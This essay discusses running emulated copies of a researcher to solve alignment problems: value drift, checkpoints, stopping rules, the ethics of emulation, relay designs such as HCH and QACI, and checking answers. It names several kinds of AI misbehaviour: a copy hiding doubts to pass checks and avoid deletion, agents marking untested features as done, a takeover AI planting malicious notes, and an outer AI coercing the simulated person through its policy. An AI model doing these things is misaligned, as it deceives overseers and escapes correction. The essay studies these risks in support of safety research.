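When the copy is working on a stated problem, only a few of its commitments need to stay fixed. Its beliefs about mathematics and AI should change, since that is the purpose of the run, and its tastes and religion can change too. Before the scan, the researcher could write a short list of commitments, such as reporting failures honestly, never hiding a flaw in the scheme, and treating people outside the simulation as more than a means of keeping the computer on. If the copy abandons one of these, the designer should stop trusting its answers, even if it has an excellent argument for the change. The designer will sometimes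 reject a copy that has learned something true, but that is acceptable if the employer can start again from an earlier state.

### Can the people inside foresee the problem?

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, worried that people in an ideal environment might become "very twisted" in ways nobody can yet predict. Social pressures might go wrong, or people might find a future so attractive that they ignore its faults. He argued that we can't define human values as the outcome of such a process if we already know ways it could fail.

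Someone replied that the people inside can think about these failures too. They could develop a theory of what goes wrong, quarantine part of their society and study it from outside. Any problem they can anticipate and fix by watching for it shouldn't occur.

Armstrong called this an almost fully general answer, because it leaves every problem to our wiser selves. He had thought of some of the failures himself and didn't trust other people to think of them, even in ideal conditions. They might also notice a failure too late, after they had altered themselves. Since other people outside the simulation would think of still more problems, he thought it might need a huge number of different people. But a larger society brings more of the social pressures that worried him.

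His critics asked why people today should be in a better position than their simulated successors. Armstrong answered that we understand the pressures we are under better than those they will face, and that we agree more with our own values than with whatever theirs become. He would therefore work on the values now and leave the technical problems to the simulated people. Another participant thought it might be enough to give them a core set of warnings and let them discover the rest.

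The reply to Armstrong works well for problems that leave the copy's judgement intact. If the copy notices that it is sleeping badly and making mistakes, it can take a holiday. The reply works badly when the problem affects the copy's ability to notice that something is wrong. Someone who gradually becomes certain that all criticism is malicious will dismiss a colleague who points this out. A list of warnings in the library is still useful, because the copy can read it in year 1, while its judgement is as good as the researcher's.

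### If the risk is 0.1% a year

Nobody has measured how often serious drift would occur, so any number is an illustration. Suppose the chance is 0.1% in each year that it hasn't already happened, and that a copy that drifts never recovers. The chance of drift within *T* years is then:

1 − 0.999^*T*

This is about 4% over a forty-year career and 63% over a thousand years. To keep the thousand-year risk to 5%, the designer would have to cut the yearly chance to about 0.005%, or one in 20,000.

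The risk of drift over a long run depends heavily on whether drift is permanent. *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* supports that assumption for lost values, but a copy might recover from resentment or a bad argument. If a drifted copy has a 1% chance of recovering each year, the chance that the copy is in a drifted state in year 1,000 falls from 63% to about 9%. Reliably correcting the copy about once a century could therefore help more than making its office slightly calmer.

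People may also differ in how likely they are to drift. If half of the candidates would never drift and the other half have a 0.2% chance of drifting each year, the average yearly chance is still 0.1%. But the chance that a randomly chosen candidate drifts within a thousand years is about 43%. A designer who could identify the candidates who never drift would avoid the problem.

We can combine the drift calculation with the earlier model of a problem that needs one lucky idea, keeping the 50% chance that it is within reach and the rate of 1% a year.

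| Run ends in year | Solves it before drifting | Drifts before solving it | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 16% | 4% | 80% |
| 100 | 30% | 8% | 62% |
| 300 | 44% | 17% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 45% | 36% | 18% |

Running the copy past year 300 adds very little to the chance of a sound answer and more than doubles the chance that the copy drifts first. The employer should trust an answer from year 50 more than one from year 900, unless outsiders can check it. If the problem takes much longer to solve, the employer gives up more by stopping early.

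### Copies, checkpoints and stopping rules

The designer can run several copies in separate offices and compare their commitments every fifty years. If one wants something that the others don't, at least one of them has probably changed. Suppose three copies drift independently, at 0.1% a year. After a century, each has about a 10% chance of having drifted, but the chance that at least two have is only 2.5%, so a majority vote is quite reliable. After a thousand years, the chance that at least two have drifted is about 69%, compared with 63% for a single copy, because voting only helps while most of the copies are still sound.

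The copies also share a brain, a past and a library. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the researcher has a weakness that a century in this office will certainly bring out. Then a hundred copies are as likely to go wrong together as one copy is to go wrong alone, and their agreement would make the employer more confident. A commenter on a later proposal by Christiano made the same point. Averaging over many runs can remove chance errors, but not a tendency towards a wrong line of argument, whether it comes from the person or from their strange surroundings. The stable differences among the Mars-500 crew suggest that such personal tendencies could be important.

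Copies of different people are less likely to share a weakness. If they work separately, they can't put social pressure on one another either. But they will disagree about many things for ordinary reasons, so the designer will find it harder to tell when disagreement is a sign of drift.

A checkpoint is a saved state of the simulation. The designer can use one to wake a copy from year 0 and have it interview the copy from year 300, using questions the researcher wrote before the run. At ten thousand times normal speed, a two-day interview takes about 17 seconds outside the simulation. The younger copy can recognise a broken commitment that the older one no longer notices. However, the older copy has had three centuries to prepare its case and knows its interviewer extremely well, so the younger copy should record its verdict on the written answers before the two talk.

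The copy's answers have to be compared with its answers from year 0, because slow drift is almost invisible from one year to the next. If the copy changes its answers to a random 0.5% of the questions each year and never changes an answer back, 99.5% of its answers will match the previous year's, but only about 22% of the original answers will remain by year 300.

People outside could inspect the copy too, but they have little time. The run takes just over 36 days of the six weeks, so pausing it for half a day every simulated century would use up nearly all the days left for judging the answer.

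If the copy fails a check, the designer can go back to an earlier checkpoint. The same program with the same inputs would drift again, so the designer has to change the program or its inputs. Giving the restored copy the later copy's notes would save the later copy's work, but the notes may contain the argument that caused the drift.

A stopping rule limits how long an undetected problem can continue. The designer might end the run in year 300, after fifty years without progress, or when the copy breaks one of its commitments. The copy should be able to stop the run itself, but someone else must be able to stop it too, since a copy that has drifted may want to continue. If stopping means deletion, the copy has a strong reason to hide its doubts and learn how to pass the checks. It would have less reason to do so if the employer promised to keep it running in a pleasant environment afterwards.

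### What the employer owes the copy

That promise may be a moral duty as well as a sensible precaution. If a faithful brain emulation can suffer, the researcher's employer is proposing to confine someone for centuries to benefit other people.

*AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes Emma, a fictional emulation that a company builds from thousands of people's brain scans. It lists ten ways the company wrongs her, including confinement, suffering, secret surveillance, deception and the destruction of her copies. Emma performs much worse after more than a hundred subjective years, so the company keeps resetting her to earlier states. It finds that she does office work best when she believes she has just woken from a nap after a nice holiday. Resetting an emulation to a checkpoint like this would also be a very effective way to limit drift.

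Bradley and Saad doubt the obvious remedies are enough. Backups reduce the risk of destroying someone, but they create more people whom the company may delete. Giving Emma a great deal of pleasure doesn't make up for the wrongs done to her, just as supporting a colleague's pay rise doesn't entitle you to punch her. A later copy's pleasure also doesn't help an earlier copy that suffered. The company could train Emma to consent, but she can't have consented to that training beforehand.

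The researcher's copy is in a better position on this last point, because the researcher is an adult who can agree before the scan and the copy will remember agreeing. But she can't know what year 400 will be like, and the copy living through it may no longer accept her decision. Bradley and Saad also argue that consent needs stronger evidence when someone accepts serious harm for others, such as by donating a kidney to a stranger. The Mars-500 volunteers could leave on any day. The employer should give the copy the same right, ask regularly whether it wants to continue, and offer an alternative to deletion if it says no.

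Pausing a copy and keeping its saved state seems easier to justify than deleting it, if someone really intends to resume it. Resetting is harder to judge. Losing an afternoon matters little, but a copy reset from year 300 to year 200 loses a century of memories, and perhaps friends who still remember it. The employer might need that reset for a safe answer, and should get the copy's consent to a possible reset beforehand.

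Some safeguards conflict with these claims. Secret tests can reveal how the copy behaves when it thinks nobody is watching, but they involve surveillance and deception. The researcher could agree in advance to occasional tests without knowing when they will happen. If the employer doesn't use secret tests, drift will be harder to find.

An employer who is unsure whether the copy is conscious still has to take the risk of harming it seriously. Bradley and Saad think that even a 1% chance that an emulation has interests comparable to a human's is enough for that risk to need justifying. They point out that nobody would accept a risk that high from an airline. Ten copies running for a thousand years each live ten thousand years in total, and 1% of that is a hundred years of a person's life. The argument applies less clearly to a trained imitation, which may not work like a brain. An outer AI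 that only roughly estimates the answer may not create anyone who could suffer.

The employer can also keep the run short. In the last table's illustrative figures, ending it in year 300 instead of year 1,000 lowers the chance of a sound answer by less than two percentage points and could spare the copy 700 more years of work.

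## Replacing one long run with many short sessions

Ending the run in year 300 still requires one mind to stay sound for three centuries. A designer can avoid this by dividing a thousand years of work among many copies of the researcher, each of which works for a few hours or days, writes notes and stops. The next copy starts with the researcher's memories from the day of the scan, reads the notes and continues.

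Four proposals do something like this, but they differ in what passes from one session to the next.

| Design | One session | What the next person gets |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated day | The researcher lives through the same day again | Her written notes |
| HCH | A person answers one question | A smaller question, and answers to any questions they ask in turn |
| QACI | A person works through a fixed interval in the past | A file of fixed length |
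| Delegation to later selves | A person decides who should decide next | Their own memories |

### Repeating the same day

The simplest version came from a reader of johnswentworth's post, as a way to avoid forecasting distant years. The researcher would wake up again and again on the same date, with a written record of all her previous work but no memory of doing it. If *n*ₖ is the record she finds on morning *k*, and *W* stands for what she does with it by the evening, then:

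*n*ₖ₊₁ = *W*(*n*ₖ)

Everything a long-lived copy would carry in her head has to pass through *n*. In practice, the date would advance with the real one, so at ten thousand times normal speed she would live through each date about ten thousand times.

A predictive model used in this way never has to predict 2050, so an AI from 2050 can't write the answer. An AI could still take control during the repeated day, a risk the earlier illustration put at 3% a year, or about 0.008% a day. If the model reuses one version of the outside world, 0.008% is the risk for the whole chain. But if it draws a new version each time, a thousand years of repeated days would include about 30 days in which an AI had taken over, and the AI on any of those days could leave a malicious note for all the days after it. The reader thought the risk would shrink further if the model had enough information about the present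 to predict with confidence that no takeover was under way.

Short days also suit a trained imitation. In the earlier example, small errors compounded into about 50 wrong steps over a run of 1,000. Ten separate days of 100 steps would produce about five in total, as long as the errors didn't get into the notes. The researcher's employer can check some of these days by giving her the same notes in the morning and comparing what she writes with what the imitation wrote. She could do this perhaps thirty times in six weeks. That would probably reveal a common fault, but there would be only a 26% chance of catching one that affects 1% of days.

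Every copy starts with the researcher's original mood and commitments, so no copy spends decades growing resentful or forgetting why the work matters. Values can still drift from copy to copy through the notes, but people outside the simulation can read and delete a note, which is much easier than editing a mind.

### People who consult copies of themselves

HCH arranges the sessions as a tree. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2018) imagines a man called Hugh who can ask a machine questions. The machine answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine, so he is in effect consulting a copy of himself.

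If the researcher has a day to decide whether a conjecture is true, she may see that it would follow from three lemmas and ask the machine about each. One copy of her receives only the first lemma and splits it into smaller pieces. Another receives a piece small enough to prove and returns the proof. The answers go back up the tree until the researcher at the top can put them together. Copies in different branches don't know about one another, so they might prove the same lemma thousands of times.

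The splitting has to stop somewhere, because if every copy passed the question on unchanged, nobody would do any work. A copy should answer what it can, ask only smaller questions, and admit when it has made no progress. Without a rule like this, the definition may allow more than one answer. One reader suggested that the copies could all end up returning a message that persuades whoever reads it to return it too. paulfchristiano agreed that several solutions can exist when the questions don't get smaller, and said designers would have to do some work to rule out a bad one.

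A reader called cousin_it asked what a limited tree with ten levels could do if each person had a day and ten questions. paulfchristiano guessed that it could roughly "go from no calculus to general relativity", at least if people could also pass on pointers to other messages. He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it doubted this because a day isn't long enough to become fluent in calculus.

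That tree would contain about 1.1 billion people and do three million years of work. If everyone asked all ten questions at once, the longest sequence of work would last ten days. If they waited for each answer before asking the next question, the sequence could last three million years. In both cases, nobody would have more than a day to understand any part of the subject.

A tree this large can also spread bad ideas, even though everyone in it is trying to help. If one session in a million returns a false but very persuasive message, with a plea to pass it to the top, there will be about 1,100 of these messages, and the most persuasive will be passed furthest up the tree.

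### Finding a person by a file

QACI, the question-answer counterfactual interval, uses a short session that takes place before the AI starts pursuing its goal. A computer produces a large file of random data, perhaps a gigabyte, and shows it to the user, who has a day to think before she sends back a file of her own. The AI's goal depends on what she would have sent back if the first file had contained a real question.

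The random data works as a label. A random gigabyte almost certainly occurs nowhere else, so a program that finds the file in a complete description of the universe has also found the computer, the person sitting in front of it and the day. Her recorded reply marks the end of the interval. The AI can then learn about her in other ways, for instance by scanning her brain. The day is over before the AI starts, so the AI can't influence what happened.

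Leake and Persson, of the alignment organisation Orthogonal, turned the idea into mathematics. They look for a pair of programs, *f* and *g*. Given the state of the world, *f* separates it into the file *b* and everything else, *τ*. The second program puts the world back together with another file, *b*′, of the same length:

*f*(world) = (*b*, *τ*)

*g*(*b*′, *τ*) = the world with *b*′ in place of *b*

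If the whole world were the number 739402118 and the file were its middle three digits, *f* would extract 402 and *g* could replace it with 915, giving 739915118. In the real world, the file is a pattern of electric charges inside a machine made of atoms, and many pairs of programs could replace it, including some that also change unrelated things, such as the positions of the continents. Leake and Persson therefore require *f* to recover exactly *b*′ and *τ* from the changed world. They give more weight to programs that are short and quick to run, and to changed worlds that share more of their past with the real one.

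The calculation then searches the future of the changed world for the user's reply. She attaches a signature, a code calculated from both the question and the reply, so the calculation can distinguish her reply from other files. Computing the code takes a long time. Slow programs get less weight, so this should count against any search program that invents a reply and signs it itself.

To continue the work, the first simulated user replies with a formula that calls for another session and uses her notes as the new question. The second user lives through the same day, finds the notes where the random data used to be, adds what she can and calls for a third session. Eventually a user returns a final answer, which in Leake and Persson's version is a rule for scoring the AI's possible actions. Users can also branch the work, for example by starting fifty chains from different ideas and having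 a later session compare the results.

Long chains of sessions are fragile. If each session has a 1-in-100,000 chance of an accident, such as a truck hitting the user or coffee spilling on her keyboard, a chain of 365,000 one-day sessions has about a 97% chance of breaking. Running two slightly different versions of each session would cut this to about 0.004%, provided that the accidents are independent and the next step can detect a garbled file. A second version helps much less if the bad reply looks like a good one, as it might if someone else's AI took over the computer during the session and wrote the reply itself.

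One critic questioned whether such counterfactuals are well defined. The formula always gives some answer, but a world in which random noise becomes a long letter from oneself is strange, and each further session makes it stranger. Another reader doubted that a user who loses her memory after every session could solve alignment with only a gigabyte of notes. The reply was that a gigabyte is a lot of text, but at 250 words a minute she would need about 11,000 hours to read it, so she would run out of time long before she filled the file. She can partly get around this by putting software in the file, because later users can run a program without reading how it works.

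### Handing decisions to a later self

Christiano's later version of indirect normativity comes from a report on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows. In this version, each short session is spent deciding whom to trust. A researcher who has to judge how good a possible future is may prefer to leave the judgement to a slightly later version of herself, who has had more time to think under the AI's protection. That later self can decide or pass the question on again. After many handovers, the question could reach someone much wiser without anyone having to trust a person very different from themselves.

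Unlike the people in the other designs, the later selves keep their memories, so they can spend years becoming fluent in a subject. But they don't get a fresh start, so the chain may end with someone the researcher would never have chosen, even if each handover looks sensible to the person who makes it.

A reader pointed out that the chain might lead to people in a very unlikely future, whom the AI couldn't predict well. Those people would also be busy with their own lives. Someone could copy one of them into a virtual room and explain the researcher's situation, but then the copy would know it wasn't in the real world, which Christiano wanted to avoid. He would instead ask people only what they want for their own future. He admitted that this might fail if they realized something had gone wrong in their past. They might keep quiet about it, because saying so could lead the AI to choose a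 different future in which they would not exist.

### What the notes leave out

This design is mainly for settling values. How well the other three work on a stated problem depends on how much of a day's work the researcher can write down. She can record a proof, a list of failed approaches or the settings that made a program run, but it is much harder to record why an approach felt hopeless, or a suspicion that two results are connected. Skills are even harder to pass on in writing, as a person can't become a violinist by reading a violinist's notes for two hours.

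In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of gas laser, which others had already built and described in print. He found that no laboratory succeeded using written sources alone, and that the successful ones had personal contact with people who had a working laser. Copies of one person should do better, because the writer and the reader share a vocabulary and training, but the reader still lacks whatever the writer learned without noticing during the session.

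Some of the loss is only working time, and the researcher has enough to spare. If the copy spends two hours of each eight-hour session reading notes, it loses a quarter of its time. The two million working hours in her thousand years become 250,000 sessions, with 1.5 million hours left for new work.

The loss is much worse if the next step takes 12 hours of unbroken thought, perhaps because she has to hold a whole argument in her head before she can see what is wrong with it. Each copy has six hours after it finishes reading, so it gets halfway, writes down what it can and stops, and then another copy starts to read. None of the 250,000 sessions completes the step, though a single copy with a continuous memory would complete it on the second day.

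That conclusion depends on 12 hours being a firm minimum. If the time varied randomly around an average of 12 hours, as in the earlier models, a six-hour stretch would be enough about 39% of the time and the chain would hardly slow down. Most real steps are probably in between, with some minimum that good notes can lower.

The notes also get longer. If every session adds a page that takes two minutes to read, after 240 sessions a copy would spend all eight hours reading. Some copies would therefore have to spend their sessions only shortening and organising the notes, and each time they might cut a detail that a later copy needs. Working in a chain of short sessions, Andrew Wiles could have repaired his proof only if one copy of him had noticed both the failed method and the abandoned one in the notes on the same day.

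### Programmers with ten minutes each

In the autumn of 2018, volunteers tried to solve problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles, in very short sessions. Each programmer had ten minutes, then handed over the code and a shared document to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. A volunteer working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The 103 programmers started 40 problems and solved four.

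Some players opened a ten-page document and spent their whole turn reading it. In the longest chain, 41 people worked on a program that contained one wrong line, and nobody found and fixed it in ten minutes. Players made the most progress when the notes gave them a clear job they could do without understanding the rest, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

The volunteers spent a total of only 48 hours, an average of 72 minutes per problem. Many chains may therefore have stopped before one person working alone would have finished. The volunteers were also new to the method, and the organisers made no careful comparison with solo work. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that relays fail, but it gives a good idea of how they fail.

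Ought (2020), a research organisation that had helped with the relay, later tested whether people could judge an argument when each of them saw only one step. By then, it had switched from splitting up tasks to splitting up the evaluation of experts' work, with more than 60 participants. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with quotations, or with smaller claims that each had their own quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Judges who had not read the review each rated single steps. The method accepted a claim only if the judges thought every step was likely to hold.

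Ought analysed 49 of these arguments, about half of them for false claims. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With two levels of argument, the method was right about 69% of the claims. It accepted 11 claims, 10 of which were true, but rejected 14 other true ones. The researchers had chosen the cut-offs for acceptance after seeing the data, and with two other choices the accuracy was 59% and 55%. They also couldn't tell whether two levels of argument were better than one.

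One mistake involved a false claim that a film was about high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the activists "kids" and "brats", meaning that they were immature adults. Anyone who read the whole review could work this out, for instance because one of them had finished college, but no short quotation made it clear. The researcher has the same difficulty when writing notes if her reason for distrusting an approach comes from forty small observations during the day. Each one looks trivial in a note, so the next copy may try the approach again.

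### Do hard problems split?

Critics of HCH say that anyone who has worked in a company could have predicted this. When a business owner and a lawyer write a contract together, the owner knows what the business needs and the lawyer knows the law, but neither knows which of the other's facts matter. An owner who was also a lawyer would usually write a better contract.

Engineering teams have similar trouble. The best solution to a problem with a laser may be to change an algorithm, or to notice that the customer never needed the feature that caused the problem. To see this, someone has to understand the laser, the algorithm, and the customer's needs. Ten engineers can manage by constantly explaining things to one another, so that each learns much of what the others know. A hundred engineers with a tenth of the time each probably couldn't.

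Supporters reply that copies of one person want the same things, so they have no office politics, and that a simulated tree can devote any amount of labour to coordination. This removes some of the reasons companies fail. But people in small companies often share a goal and still misunderstand each other, and extra labour doesn't help when one person has to hold all the relevant facts in mind at once.

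Many difficult jobs, such as manufacturing cars, split well, but a single indivisible part can hold up everything else. If an alignment problem has 100 parts and each has an independent 99% chance of splitting well, the chance that they all do is 37%. An ordinary team would give a part that doesn't split to one person for a month, but a design with day-long sessions doesn't allow that.

### AI agents that work from notes

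Language-model agents now do long tasks this way. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long job the developer regularly starts a new session or replaces the history with a summary. In the next session, the model has only what the earlier ones left behind to work from.

In 2025, an agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished the video game *Pokémon Blue* over hundreds of hours by repeatedly summarising its progress. Google reported that false statements in the agent's goals and summaries could take a very long time to correct. The agent also tended to repeat old actions instead of making new plans once its history grew well beyond 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Starting a new session from a summary can therefore help, as long as the summary is accurate.

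In November 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported on agents that built web applications over many sessions. With only a general instruction, an agent would try to build everything at once and run out of room in its context window halfway through, so the agent in the next session had to guess what had happened. In a later session, an agent would see that a lot was working and declare the job finished. The engineers fixed much of this by having the agent in the first session list more than 200 features, all marked as failing. In each later session, the agent worked on one feature, saved the code and updated a progress file. Even then, the agents sometimes marked a feature as done without testing it properly.

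In February 2026, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described a larger project. Sixteen agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler (a program that translates source code into processor instructions) over nearly 2,000 sessions. It could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Each session started with no memory of the others and relied on the code, the tests and the progress files. At one point all the agents kept fixing the same bug and overwriting each other's changes. Carlini had to divide the work for them by letting an existing compiler handle most of the files. Towards the end, new features often broke old ones.

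These agents did far better than the programmers in the relay, partly because each session allowed much more than ten minutes' worth of work. A compiler also suits the method because most of what a new session needs is in the code, and a test shows whether a change worked even if nobody remembers why it was made. The model had already been trained on a great deal of writing about compilers, so it didn't have to learn a new subject during the project. The projects provide little evidence about work on a field that doesn't exist yet, where an agent might have to pass on a new way of thinking to the next session.

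### How long should a session be?

In principle, a chain of short sessions can follow any written method that a long-lived copy can follow, because written notes can replace memory. In practice, the chain does about as well as the long-lived copy when a newcomer can quickly read the state of the work and no step takes longer than a session. Large calculations, searches through many cases, software with good tests, and formal proofs whose plan has already been found often meet these conditions.

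The long-lived copy has a clear advantage when she has to change before she can take the next step, for instance by becoming fluent in a new branch of mathematics or learning from experience which definitions are useful. Much of alignment research seems to require this kind of change, so day-long sessions would be a poor choice for the researcher's problem. But she doesn't need a thousand-year session either. The table assumes that a copy always reads notes for two hours.

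| Working hours in a session | Share spent reading | Longest unbroken step |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (a day) | 25% | 6 hours |
| 40 (a week) | 5% | 38 hours |
| 2,000 (a year) | 0.1% | 1,998 hours |

Even if a copy needed a month to absorb the notes properly, that would take up only about 8% of a year-long session. A year is long enough to learn a good deal of a new subject, and all six Mars-500 volunteers completed a longer confinement. At the earlier illustrative rate, each session would have a 0.1% chance of value drift. Over a thousand sessions, at least one copy would probably drift, but the next would start afresh, so the drift could affect later sessions only through the notes.

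With a brain emulation, the employer can also save a copy after it has learned something. One copy might study the necessary mathematics for five years and then answer questions from an unchanged copy of the researcher. If the answers are satisfactory, every later session can start from the trained copy, so nobody has to learn the mathematics again. After ten such rounds, the starting copy would be fifty years older than the researcher was at the scan. QACI has no equivalent of the saved copy, because its user begins every session on the same day in the past. If she didn't know calculus that morning, she has to learn it again in every session that needs it.

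## Getting an answer out and checking it

The simulation ends by producing a file, however the designer divides up the time. The researcher's employer then has about five days to decide whether to act on it. The kind of answer in the file determines what anyone can check in that time.

| Form of the answer | What outsiders can check | What they have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Every step, with a program | That the theorem is the one they need |
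| Plan, such as an alignment scheme | Its arguments, and how it performs in tests | How it performs in situations nobody tested |
| Goal, such as a utility function | How it ranks outcomes they already understand | How it ranks all the others |
| Single number, as in Christiano's design | Whether the program really produced it | Everything else |

The single number is the hardest to check because it is meant for the outer AI, not for people. A person looking at a value of 0.8 could not tell whether it was right.

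For a stated problem, the designer can ask for something easier to check. The copy could formally prove a narrow property of the AI system and list predictions about experiments nobody has done yet. If the first 20 are surprising and turn out to be right, the employer has some reason to believe the rest.

### Solving and verifying

Some answers that take years to find can be checked in minutes. In 1903, the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2^67 − 1 is the product of 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. He reportedly said that finding these factors had taken him three years of Sundays. Anyone can check them with one multiplication, without trusting Cole or knowing how he found them.

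The employer can quickly check some answers to the researcher's problem. If the AI system is unsafe, her copy might find a particular input that makes the system try to copy itself to another computer. The employer can give the system that input in an isolated laboratory and watch what it does. Confirming that no such input exists is much harder, because there is no comparable test unless the copy can turn the claim into a theorem.

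At the other extreme, the checker has to think for nearly as long as the solver did. Suppose the copy spent sixty years trying definitions of deception and settled on one after all the others failed. A reviewer might need only a day to follow the proof that starts from this definition. But to judge whether the definition is right, she might need the feel for the subject that the copy got from sixty years of failures.

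The amount of material is also a problem. If the copy writes one page per working day, it will have written about 250,000 pages after a thousand years. At four pages an hour, checking them would take 62,500 hours, or one forty-hour week for about 1,560 reviewers. The copy can greatly reduce this work by using its last fifty years to write a short, clear version and formalise whatever it can, which takes less than two days outside the simulation.

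In an online discussion about leaving alignment research to AI, one commenter pointed out that people delegate thinking all the time, and that most office jobs consist of it. People do this because it is often easier to be confident that work is correct than to do it. But someone who hires an accountant also gets regular feedback, such as complaints from the tax office. A flaw in an alignment scheme could go unnoticed until the one time the scheme has to work.

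A flawed scheme that reaches the employer has already passed the copy's own checks, so its flaws will tend to be ones that people who think like the researcher miss. Suppose that half of the schemes that reach the reviewers are sound and that the reviewers accept 90% of the sound ones. If they accept 5% of the flawed ones, a scheme they accept has about a 95% chance of being sound. If they accept 60% of the flawed ones, that chance falls to 60%. AI assistants that look for flaws might help, since people can often confirm a flaw once it has been pointed out.

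### Gao's argument for checking the simulation

In 2025, the alignment researcher Leo Gao suggested checking the simulation instead of the answer. Gao argued that if someone claimed to have solved alignment, people would ultimately use their own reasoning to judge whether the argument was correct. Even a formal proof requires this, because someone has to choose which theorem to prove and explain why that theorem shows the approach is sound. If the solution depends on a new way of looking at the world, people still have to use their present judgement to decide whether to accept it.

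Human judgement therefore limits how good a solution people could ever reach, and that limit may be well short of certainty. Gao thought a philosophically straightforward way to reach the limit was to put some smart, thoughtful people in a simulation and run it for a long time. People outside would need to verify that the simulation was correct and that the uploads were accurate, but not the solution itself. He considered this verification difficult but plausibly doable.

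This replaces a philosophical question with an engineering one, which the employer would have to answer only once, however many problems the simulated people solved. But the argument assumes that we would still want to rely on their judgement after a thousand years. An accurate simulation shows what these people would conclude, but their conclusions could still be wrong.

Wei Dai, who has long written about AI and philosophy, replied that alignment researchers had had this idea for years, and cited Christiano's proposal. He asked how anyone could carry it out without real uploading, which nobody was on track to achieve within two to four years. The alternative would be to work out how people judge alignment arguments and build that judgement into an AI. This would require an explicit understanding of philosophical reasoning, which nobody has.

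Dai said philosophy lacks the equivalent of a proof checker. Mathematicians can write one because they agree on what counts as a valid step. He described philosophical problems as confusing problems that we have no established method for solving, so nobody knows what the equivalent program should check. In practical research inspired by Christiano's idea, such as having AI systems debate each other, the systems therefore have to learn good reasoning from human examples. Dai thought this was unlikely to work well.

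Gao and Dai disagree less than they seem to. If accurate uploads existed, the employer would know from Gao's plan what to check. Without them, the employer would have to use something like a trained imitation, and someone would have to judge whether it reasons well about questions that its record doesn't cover. Gao was trying to avoid that same difficulty. Dai's objection matters much less for a theorem, because proof checkers already exist.

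### How to verify a simulation

Suppose emulation works after all and the employer wants to follow Gao's plan. The obvious first test is whether the copy makes the same choices as the researcher. If they agree in 300 tests out of 300, the employer can be about 95% confident that they would differ in fewer than 1% of similar cases. Lowering that 1% to one in a million would take about three million tests, far more than the researcher has time for. She also wouldn't always make the same choice on different days, so a fair test has to allow for some differences.

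Slow changes are even harder to test. After the copy has run for thirty simulated years, the researcher will be only about a day older, so nobody can compare the copy with the person she would have become. The employer would have to test the parts of the simulation separately. Neuroscientists could check how accurately the scan recorded her connections, whether the model's neurons respond like real ones, and whether its learning rule matches how living brains learn.

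The computer is easier to check. Suppose the program is deterministic and the employer has saved its state at the end of every simulated year. A thousand other machines could then each rerun one year and check that the result matches the next saved state. At ten thousand times normal speed, this would take 53 minutes. The check would use as much computation as the original run, but it would reveal any hardware faults or tampering during that run.

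The employer would also have to confirm that nobody had altered the library and that the file is the one the copy wrote. None of these checks would show whether the copy's values had drifted, so the employer would also need the checkpoints and interviews described earlier.

### When the outer AI has to guess

In Christiano's design, nobody can run the simulation, because its definition includes a computer with no limits. So the outer AI has to guess what the simulated person would say.

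The AI can still act sensibly without knowing the answer. Let *U*(*a*) be the value of action *a* according to the simulated person's answer. Christiano would have the AI choose the action with the highest expected value, given its uncertainty about *U*. Suppose the AI assigns a 90% chance to a drastic plan having a value of 1, and a 10% chance to the plan being a disaster with a value of −100. The plan's expected value is 0.9 − 10 = −9.1, so the AI should wait if waiting has a value of 0.

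This works only if the AI's beliefs about *U* are reasonable. Unlike a prediction of what the researcher will say tomorrow, a prediction of what she would have concluded in year 900 can never be checked, so the AI could be badly overconfident and have no way of learning this.

In a 2012 essay, Christiano argues that the AI could at least infer what we can infer. People can't calculate *U* either, but we can be fairly sure that it would count torture as bad. If the AI can carry out any reasoning we can, it will know to avoid anything we suspect would be bad.

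One reader objected with an example from cryptography. A cryptographic hash is a code that a computer can easily calculate from a file but can't feasibly turn back into the file. Suppose engineers replace the brain recordings in the definition of the person with a hash of the recordings, long enough that no other recordings match it. They also add an instruction to search all possible files for the one with this hash and then continue as before.

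Mathematically, the new definition picks out the same person and gives the same result. We can be fairly sure it counts torture as bad, because we know the recordings came from a human. But the AI can't work this out from the definition unless it can break the hash. Even if the recordings were only 256 bits long, a machine that tried a billion billion files per second would need more than 10^51 years to try them all.

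So we can't safely assume that the AI can do all the reasoning we can, because some of ours depends on knowing where the definition came from. Nobody would scramble the recordings on purpose, but ordinary brain recordings might be nearly as useless as scrambled ones to an AI that can't interpret them. The reader admitted having no strong argument for this, but it seemed implausible to them that the AI could get a usable model of a human from the recordings with roughly the computing power that an ordinary emulation needs.

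As a fallback, Christiano suggests in his essay that the AI could notice how well people predict one another and either imitate their reasoning or ask them. The reader replied that the AI would need a usable model of a human before it could imitate human reasoning. The reader also wondered what the AI would ask people, since nobody knows how to define torture formally.

The fallback looks more promising now than it did in 2012, because language models learn a great deal about people from text. They can easily predict that someone would still oppose torture after a thousand years of thought. It is much harder to predict which alignment scheme she would have found in year 900. Christiano's argument may therefore give some protection against obvious disasters, but it doesn't give the employer a solution.

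### How the outer AI could influence the answer

Even if the simulation takes no input, the outer AI could influence the simulated person through the kind of blackmail described earlier. She has good reason to predict what the AI will do with her answer, so the AI could choose how it makes decisions partly to influence her.

Suppose she is choosing between a demanding goal, such as a world in which people live well, and an easy one, such as keeping a counter at its maximum. The AI adopts a policy that it will behave harmlessly if she chooses the easy goal and cause terrible damage if she chooses the demanding one. She predicts this and chooses the easy goal to prevent the damage, although the two have never exchanged a message.

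The reader who raised this worry in 2012 considered it a pretty strong argument against indirect normativity as a whole. Someone replied that the people inside should avoid running the outer AI for the same reason they should avoid running any other unsafe AI, so this wasn't an additional problem. The reader accepted the point, but the people inside might also predict the AI without running it, by reasoning about it in general terms.

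The researcher's copy is safer because it works on a stated problem, and an outer AI would gain little by steering it towards one valid proof over another.

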